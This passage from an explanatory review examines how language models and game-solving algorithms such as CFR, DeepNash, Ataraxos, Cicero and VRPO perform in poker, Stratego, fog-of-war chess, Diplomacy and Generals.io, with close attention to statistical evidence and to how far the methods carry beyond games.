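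The instructions may have encouraged this, because each model was asked to maximise its expected winnings against a solver that approximates equilibrium. Mixing gains nothing against such an opponent, so a model that followed the instructions perfectly would have had no reason to mix. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the models could mix if they had a reason to.

### Rules that narrow the choice

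PokerSkill, which Li and colleagues released in May 2026, surrounds a language model with rules written by experienced poker players. They argue that models know the right concepts but often apply the wrong one. The size of the pot may favour calling while the opponent's earlier bets favour folding, and the model has to decide which matters more. PokerSkill reduces this problem in five steps:

1. Ordinary code reads the cards and the betting, then labels the situation. It sorts hands into 23 classes and the betting into about 60 patterns.
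2. The code selects the advice that fits those labels. Before the flop, this includes a table of how often to raise, call or fold each hand. On the river, it includes advice on which cards make good bluffs.
3. The code calculates how much more betting the hand can justify.
4. It gives the model a short list of reasonable actions and bet sizes.
5. The model chooses one, and the code checks that it is legal.

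The third step uses two budgets, one for betting and one for calling:

```
remaining budget  =  starting budget for this type of hand
                     − total pressure of the bets so far
```

The larger a bet is relative to the pot, the more of the budget it uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a middling pair starts with a calling budget of 1.5, a pot-sized bet uses 1 and a half-pot bet uses 0.5. After calling a pot-sized bet on the flop, the player can still call a half-pot bet on the turn but should fold to another pot-sized bet. Sharing one budget across betting rounds keeps the model from making a series of calls that each look reasonable but together cost too much. The rule for hands that need another card to become strong is different and based on the price of a call.

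Li and colleagues tested the system against GTOWizard for at least 5,000 hands per version. Results are in mbb/hand with one standard error.

| Player | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| No language model | – | −132 ± 19 |

GPT-5.5 and the rules each lost 132 mbb/hand on their own, and together they lost 57. The improvement of 75 over either one alone is more than twice its standard error, so it probably isn't due to luck. The evidence that the Claude models add anything to the rules is weaker. With the rules, they did 52 and 45 mbb/hand better than the rules alone, with standard errors of about 35 and 67.

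The test of the rules alone was also harsh, because the version without a language model always took the first action on the code's unranked list. A slightly better way of choosing might have reduced its loss.

The experiment also does not show that choosing between concepts was the models' main difficulty. The code also reads the cards correctly and supplies accurate preflop frequencies, and either could account for much of the gain. GPT-5.4 lost more than GPT-5.3, which leads Li and colleagues to suggest that longer reasoning may make the difficulty worse. But the difference between the two models was well within the range of luck, and GPT-5.4 lost more than three times as much without reasoning as with it.

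PokerSkill needs no training and uses no solver during play, though its rules draw on solver results.

### Is PokerSkill stronger than Slumbot?

Li and colleagues describe all three PokerSkill versions as outperforming Slumbot because Slumbot did worse against GTOWizard, losing 194 ± 41 mbb/hand. They acknowledge that the comparison is indirect. A player who loses less than another to a common opponent may still lose to that other player directly, as a small example from Kuhn poker shows.

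The "maniac" described earlier, which bets every jack and king and calls with every queen, loses nothing on average to equilibrium play. A second player bets only kings and calls every bet, even with a jack, which can never win. Against the equilibrium in which the first player never opens the betting, this caller loses an average of 1/12 of a chip per hand. Although the maniac does better against equilibrium play, the caller beats it when the two play each other.

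| Match, averaged over both seats | Chips per hand |
|---|---|
| Maniac against equilibrium play | 0 |
| Caller against equilibrium play | −1/12 |
| Caller against maniac | +1/12 |

The caller makes a mistake with the jack but profits from the maniac's excessive bluffing, which equilibrium play does not exploit. GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill could have similar weaknesses that Slumbot happens to exploit.

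Slumbot also played its match in 2022, possibly against a different version of GTO Wizard's program. GTO Wizard's leaderboard has a column for the program's version, which suggests that the opponent changes over time.

PokerSkill could play Slumbot directly online to settle the question, but Slumbot's public interface lacks a strong correction for luck. If PokerSkill's true edge equaled the 137 mbb/hand difference between the two scores, confirming it from chip counts would take about 118,000 hands. At about 30 cents a hand for GPT-5.5, that would cost roughly $35,000.

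### Letting the model call a solver

A language model can also hand the calculation to a poker solver. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, first examined how older models such as GPT-4o and o4-mini reasoned without one. They found three recurring flaws:

- **Rules of thumb.** The models relied on rough impressions of a hand instead of working out ranges and probabilities.
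- **Factual errors.** GPT-4o called a king and ten of different suits weak and preferred to fold, though the hand had about a 60% chance of winning.
- **Actions that contradict the reasoning.** The small model Qwen2.5-3B concluded that it should fold a ten and a three, then raised.

GPT-4.1-mini graded 20 explanations from each model on a scale of 0 to 2, both for factual accuracy and for whether the model's actions matched its reasoning. In Leduc hold'em, o4-mini scored 1.56 for accuracy and 1.85 for consistency, while Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.18 and 1.53. Even the weakest model usually acted in line with its reasoning, so factual errors were the larger problem.

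Dai and colleagues then tried to improve a model's reasoning by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 examples of equilibrium actions with professional-style explanations. They followed this with reinforcement learning that rewarded actions with high regret values (those a CFR solver would play more often). The model's score for reasoning style rose from 0.95 to 1.93, close to the maximum, but its score for factual accuracy rose only from 0.86 to 1.06.

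Their other system, ToolPoker, trains the same model to send the situation to a solver. The solver returns an action along with figures such as the chance of winning, and the model uses them in its answer. The table gives chips won or lost over 100 games against programs trained with CFR methods.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc hold'em | Limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −68.5 | −101.0 |
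| Trained on solver decisions | −34.0 | −70.2 |
| Able to call a solver | −3.0 | −5.0 |

A hundred games is a very small sample, so the differences in the last column are weak evidence by themselves. In limit hold'em with a big blind of 2 chips, luck typically moves the total by about 120 chips over that many games, although playing each deal from both seats removes some of that. The better evidence for ToolPoker is that it also beat the three other programs in both games, while the original model lost to all of them.

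Dai and colleagues blame the small remaining losses on occasional errors in calling the solver, but luck is enough to explain losses of 3 and 5 chips. The gain is also unsurprising, since the model earned its main training reward for matching the solver's action. ToolPoker's results therefore show that a language model can operate a solver, but not that it has become better at working out a strategy itself.

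### Letting the model write the program

In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked language models to write poker programs, which then played one another at six-player tables. Each model could revise its program in five stages. Claude 4 Sonnet's program finished first. The leading programs generally had balanced or aggressive styles, while the lower-ranked ones played more defensively.

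This tests software engineering as well as poker. A program can keep track of suits without error and mix its actions at exact frequencies, both of which language models struggle to do when they play the hands themselves. But the tournament ranks the programs only against each other, so winning it does not show how a program would do against Slumbot or a professional. The software benchmark *CodeClash* (2025) uses the same poker engine for contests between programs that models write.

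### Models against each other

Tournaments between language models attract more attention than matches against a solver, but many have too few hands to rank the players. In the 2025 PokerBattle event, nine models played no-limit hold'em for five days. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, OpenAI's o3 won $36,691 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with $33,641. The big blind was $20 and each model played 3,799 hands, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*.

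The gap of $3,050 is about 153 big blinds, or 40 mbb/hand. Pluribus's uncorrected results against professionals imply a standard deviation of about 8.8 big blinds per hand. If results at PokerBattle varied as much, and the two models' results were independent, luck would typically move the gap between them by

```
8.8 × √2 × √3,799  ≈  770 big blinds
```

The actual gap was a fifth of that, so the event provides almost no evidence that o3 was better than Claude. Confirming a difference of 40 mbb/hand would take about 370,000 hands, or nearly a hundred events of the same length. It may take even more, because the models started with $100,000 each, or 5,000 big blinds, and deep stacks allow much larger swings. Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000, slightly more than the top three won combined. The final order may therefore have depended heavily on which models were in the largest pots against Llama.

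Smaller samples can produce implausible rankings. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), each model played only 100 hands against Slumbot. Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, won an average of 1.5 big blinds per hand, while GPT-5 lost 0.7. Luck typically moves a 100-hand average by about 2.4 big blinds in this form of the game. Qwen3-4B also failed to give a readable action in 79 of 258 attempts, and the software checked or called for it each time.

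In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) ran 50 tournaments of 20 hands, with seven models each starting every tournament with $1,000 in chips. Claude Opus 4.6 gained $15,730 in total and Grok 4 gained $3,705, while Kimi K2 lost $12,558. The variation between tournaments suggests that luck would typically move Claude's total by about $5,000, so its profit is fairly good evidence of skill at this table. Its lead over Grok is about twice the standard error, and the four models in the middle were effectively tied.

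Profits at such tables depend on who else is playing. Kimi's losses equal nearly two thirds of what Claude and Grok won. Grok 4 finished second here and third at PokerBattle, yet lost about as much to GTOWizard as a player who folds every hand. A model can do well against weak opponents and still make many mistakes that a strong one would exploit.

Singla and colleagues also scored the models on nine aspects of play, including bet sizing, bluffing and reading opponents. Grok had the highest average score, and Claude came only fifth. They conclude that ranking models by a single number such as chips is misleading. It is equally plausible that an unweighted average of the nine scores measures poker skill poorly, since some aspects matter more than others. Seven models are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the correlation of 0.57 between the two rankings was not statistically significant.

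They also let some models keep notes from earlier tournaments. GPT-5.4 gained about $115 per tournament from its notes, while Kimi lost $109 and Claude lost $43. Each comparison covered only ten pairs of tournaments, and none of the differences was significant at the 5% level, so their claim that memory helps some models and hurts others remains unproven.

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) used a larger sample of 20,000 hands, with 17 models playing at ten-player tables. GPT-5.2 ranked first in December 2025 but cost ten times as much as Gemini 3 Flash, which came third with a slightly lower rating. To reduce the effects of luck, the organisers repeated the same shuffles with the models in different seats. Even so, a model that won with one seating could be eliminated early with another.

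Google's Game Arena tested models on a much larger scale. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced its public event, a heads-up knockout for the top eight models from 2 to 4 February 2026. The ranking behind the event came from a separate round-robin. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes 20,000 hands between each pair of ten models, or 900,000 hands in total. It bases its analysis on these matches instead of the knockout, which is sensible because luck affects average results less over more hands. With stacks of 100 big blinds, luck typically moves a model's average by about 92 mbb/hand over a 20,000-hand match and by about 31 over its full 180,000 hands. Duplicate deals reduce both figures.

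Game Arena also tests whether models can adapt to an opponent. The hands come in blocks of 100, and a model sees the full record of earlier hands in the block. Its instructions are to play close to equilibrium by default and deviate only to exploit the opponent's habits. After every hand, both players see each other's cards, even if one of them folded. This speeds up learning but removes one of poker's main difficulties, since folded hands normally stay hidden.

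## How far do the methods carry beyond poker?

A poker player can't see the opponent's cards, but much else about the game is easy for a program. The rules and the odds of every card are exact. A hand ends after a few decisions, with an indisputable payoff in chips. Both players see every bet, so the only hidden information is which of 1,326 two-card hands each player holds. The methods that work in poker differ in which of these features they rely on.

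| What poker provides | What depends on it | Where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Known rules | CFR and search, which calculate the results of actions nobody has taken | most problems outside games |
| Known card odds | ranges from Bayes' rule, AIVAT's corrections for luck | markets, negotiations |
| Clear and opposed payoffs | the guarantee that an equilibrium player cannot lose on average | Diplomacy |
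| Short hands | solving a subgame to its end, low noise in sampled CFR | Stratego |
| Public actions | public belief states, as in ReBeL | fog-of-war chess |
| Few private hands | DeepStack's and ReBeL's networks, which estimate a value for each hand | Stratego |

Reinforcement learning through self-play requires the least, only a simulator of the game and a score at the end. Garrido-Merchán warns that a method that plans with a known model may be unusable when a program has to learn from sampled play.

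### Stratego: too many hidden arrangements

In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden from the opponent until it fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements at more than 10³³. ReBeL's network uses a list with a probability for each possible poker hand. A similar list for Stratego would fill more than 10²¹ terabytes at one byte per arrangement.

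DeepNash, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, keeps no such list. Its network looks at the board from one player's side and gives a probability for each move. It learned by self-play with a policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely when they lead to better results. On its own, this kind of learning can go round in circles, as in the cycle of bluffing and calling in Kuhn poker. DeepNash damps the cycle with a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. At each decision, in the form that Kubicek and colleagues give, it maximises

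```
average value of the actions  −  η × (distance from the reference strategy)
```

The solution multiplies each action's reference probability by e^(value/η) and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose the reference strategy bluffs half the time, and bluffing is currently worth half a chip more than checking. With η = 0.5, the program bluffs 73% of the time. With η = 0.1, it bluffs 99% of the time, which gives the opponent a reason to start calling every bet. The penalty also shifts the equilibrium, so the reference strategy has to follow the program's own strategy during training.

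DeepNash ranked third among the players on Gravon, an online Stratego site, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, went further at a much lower cost. Its training starts with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduces both. It also searches during play:

1. A second network, trained on Ataraxos's own games, generates plausible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
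2. The program plays each candidate move forward under these arrangements and estimates the results.
3. It treats the estimates as new training data and makes one more update to its strategy, for the current move only.

The first step assumes that the opponent plays much as Ataraxos would, and this kind of assumption makes search unsafe in poker. Stopping after one update limits the possible damage but, as Kubicek and colleagues point out, also limits what the search can gain.

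In 2025 the Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost one and drew four. If the games were independent, a player only as strong as Niemeijer would do this well about once in 4,000 attempts. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt to him. Twenty games may still be too few to find a subtle weakness, but visitors to that year's world championship won only two of another 40. Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars, and they estimate that the computing for earlier industrial research on Stratego cost millions.

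### Fog-of-war chess: little common knowledge

In fog-of-war chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to. They often don't know what the opponent has just played or how much of their position the opponent has seen.

A poker subgame includes every deal consistent with the players' common knowledge. This approach works badly in chess with hidden information. For example, White might know that the true position is 1 or 2. In position 2, Black could not rule out position 3, and in position 3, White could not rule out position 4. White knows that 3 and 4 are wrong, but a search based on common knowledge has to include them because Black may not know that White has ruled them out. In a real game, chains like this branch into far too many positions to search.

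Knowledge-limited subgame solving shortens the chain. An early version froze the players' strategies at the edge of the subgame. Kubicek and colleagues use a version that keeps only the positions the program itself considers possible, here 1 and 2, and lets both players' strategies change within them. Obscuro, the superhuman fog-of-war chess program that Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2025, also leaves the strategies unfrozen.

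The shortcut weakens the safety guarantee. In the example, the program works out Black's play in position 2 as if Black knew that position 3 was impossible. An opponent who doesn't know this may play differently, so without extra constraints, safe subgame solving no longer gives the protection it gives in poker. Obscuro's results show that the search can beat strong human players, but they don't establish a limit on how much a perfect opponent could win.

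### Diplomacy: predicting people

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game about conquering Europe. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. The game has no dice or hidden pieces, but nobody knows whether an ally will keep a promise. Two players can also both gain by working together, so the game lacks the opposed interests that the guarantee in heads-up poker depends on.

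Suppose England and France can defeat Germany if they attack together, either this year or next. Both plans are equilibria. A program that trains only with copies of itself will settle on one of them, but it will not learn from this which plan a human ally expects. Finding a good joint plan does not ensure that separate players will choose the same one, and Garrido-Merchán lists this problem among the cases where results for a single planner do not carry over.

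Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, therefore learned from records of human games. A language model read and wrote the messages, while a planning system predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own. The planner used the same type of penalty as DeepNash, but its reference strategy imitated people. Suppose people keep a certain kind of promise 80% of the time, and the planner estimates that breaking it is worth one point more than keeping it. With η = 1, the planner predicts they will keep it about 60% of the time. Without the penalty, it would predict that they always break it.

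In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. This is the level of a strong human player, but well short of Libratus's results against specialists.

A program using Ataraxos's techniques also beat the best existing programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. In those tests, the same program played both partners, so they had already learned the same conventions, which makes cooperation easier.

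### Have policy gradients caught up with CFR?

DeepNash and Ataraxos reached the top level of Stratego play without CFR. Their success raised the question of whether simple policy gradient methods are now better than CFR for hidden-information games in general.

CFR is awkward to use with neural networks because its guarantee covers only the average strategy across iterations. A table can store that average directly, but *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024) notes that a network stores a strategy indirectly, in its weights. Programs such as Deep CFR therefore train another network to imitate the average.

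In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared seven learning methods on a version of Liar's Dice and four small board games with hidden moves, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The comparison took 7,000 training runs and almost 40 processor years. Three general policy gradient methods, including the widely used PPO, did best overall. ESCHER, the one method based on CFR, was not competitive in any of the five games.

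They also found that PPO probably did badly in earlier comparisons because its bonus for random play was too small. PPO worked best with a bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, while common software libraries set it at 0.01 or less.

*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports the other side. It introduces neural versions of newer, faster forms of CFR and tests them on eight standard games. The new methods converged faster than earlier neural versions of CFR in most games. Two older policy gradient methods reached an exploitability of 0.01 in Kuhn poker but did poorly in more complex games. In a form of hold'em that ends after the flop, the new CFR methods won more than 11 chips per hand on average from five rule-based players, while an older form of Deep CFR lost 7.8.

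These two studies don't contradict each other, because neither tested the other's strongest methods. Xu and colleagues left out PPO, and Rudolph and colleagues tested only one neural form of CFR. Rudolph and colleagues say their results do not establish the general claim, since four of their five games are similar and other settings or longer training might change the ranking. Neural CFR also has trouble in small games. In *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026), Deep CFR nearly converged in Kuhn poker but struggled in Leduc hold'em.

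In May 2026, Fan and Farina identified a flaw in the way PPO usually estimates how good an action was, which is that the estimate depends partly on later actions that the players chose at random. In matching pennies, the first player wins a point if both players choose the same side of a coin and loses one otherwise. If the second player chooses at random, heads is worth zero to the first player on average, but PPO credits it with +1 or −1 in each training game. Even perfect estimates of each position's value do not remove this noise. In chess the noise fades as a program settles on its best moves, but equilibrium players in games with hidden information have to keep randomising.

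Their method, VRPO, corrects for each later action. In its simplest form, the correction is

```
average value over all actions, weighted by their probabilities
  −  value of the action chosen
```

If the second player also chooses heads, the result is +1 and the correction is 0 − 1 = −1, so the total is zero. If the second player chooses tails, the result is −1 and the correction is +1, so the total is again zero. AIVAT corrects for a program's random choices in the same way, but it is used to score matches, while VRPO is used during training.

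The table gives exploitability in two of the board games, where a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. "Abrupt" means that a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn. The PSRO method builds up a collection of best responses.

| Method | Abrupt Dark Hex | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| Best form of CFR, with a full table | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
| VRPO | 0.079 | 0.090 |
| Best of four other policy gradient methods, same settings | 0.124 | 0.117 |
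| PSRO, at a setting better than about 90% of those tried | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The rows come from two papers that used different amounts of training, so small differences between the papers mean little. The gap between the first row and the others is too large for the difference in training to explain. A perfect opponent would win 54% of Dark Hex games against VRPO, but only 50.03% against the CFR strategy. CFR is still far more precise when a table of the whole game fits in memory. The dispute is about games too large for such a table, and nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in the largest of them.

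VRPO's lead over other policy gradient methods is also smaller than it looks in the table. The shared settings suited VRPO, and one of the other methods reached an exploitability of 0.095 in Dark Hex with a weaker penalty. When each method uses its best reported setting, VRPO's exploitability is about a quarter lower in Dark Hex and 15% lower in tic-tac-toe.

In no-limit hold'em, VRPO beat Slumbot by 33 ± 19 mbb/hand over a million hands, without searching during play. Fan and Farina acknowledge that the win is not decisive, since the margin is only 1.7 standard errors. ReBeL, which searches with CFR, had beaten Slumbot by a larger and much clearer margin, although it may have played a different version. CFR with search therefore still has the stronger record in poker.

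The best recent evidence for plain self-play comes from Generals.io, a game that requires much longer plans than poker and in which players expand armies across a mostly hidden map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program with PPO for seven days on four graphics processors. It trained only against its current self, used no human games, and received a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

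An untrained program that moves at random almost never captures the enemy base on a full-sized map, so Straka and colleagues first trained the program with the two bases close together and gradually moved them apart. The match results don't show how well the program would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

### Security, bargaining and markets

The Alberta researchers pointed to trading and negotiation when they argued for studying poker, and Sokota and colleagues add military conflict. In principle, CFR can handle any two-player game with opposed interests whose rules a programmer can write down. Related methods have also succeeded in Stratego and Generals.io, which supports the view that the approach is useful beyond poker.

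Deployed uses are much rarer than proposals. The clearest is in poker, where players study with commercial solvers. Strategy Robot, a company that Sandholm founded, has applied this line of research to defence, but outsiders have little evidence of how well the methods work there. Sandholm also developed algorithms that a national kidney exchange uses, but matching donors with patients is an optimisation problem without a bluffing opponent, so this use is weak evidence about whether poker methods transfer.

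Most of the other applications are still research. Xu and colleagues mention negotiation, security and medical treatment. Rudolph and colleagues cite work that uses methods from this family for network intrusion, radar jamming, air combat and self-driving cars.

The main objection to using these methods beyond poker is that real problems rarely have known rules and opposed interests. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a "fast, accurate" simulator. An equilibrium strategy protects a player only in the game the program solved.

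Even when a program solves a game exactly, its guaranteed limit on losses can fail if one of the payoffs it was given is wrong. Suppose a guard can protect one of two buildings, and a thief who picks the unguarded one takes what is inside. If the guard believes that building A holds goods worth 3 and building B goods worth 1, the equilibrium is to guard A three quarters of the time, which should limit the average loss to 0.75 whatever the thief does. But if B's goods are also worth 3, a thief who always goes to B takes 2.25 on average. Guarding each building half the time would have limited the loss to 1.5.

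In poker, the value of each result is the number of chips won or lost. A security planner has to estimate the attacker's payoffs, and the attacker may choose badly even by their own standards. Bargaining also has the difficulty seen in Diplomacy, because a buyer and a seller both lose if they miss a deal that would have suited them. A bargaining program would therefore need evidence of how people negotiate, as Cicero did, as well as a method for finding equilibria.
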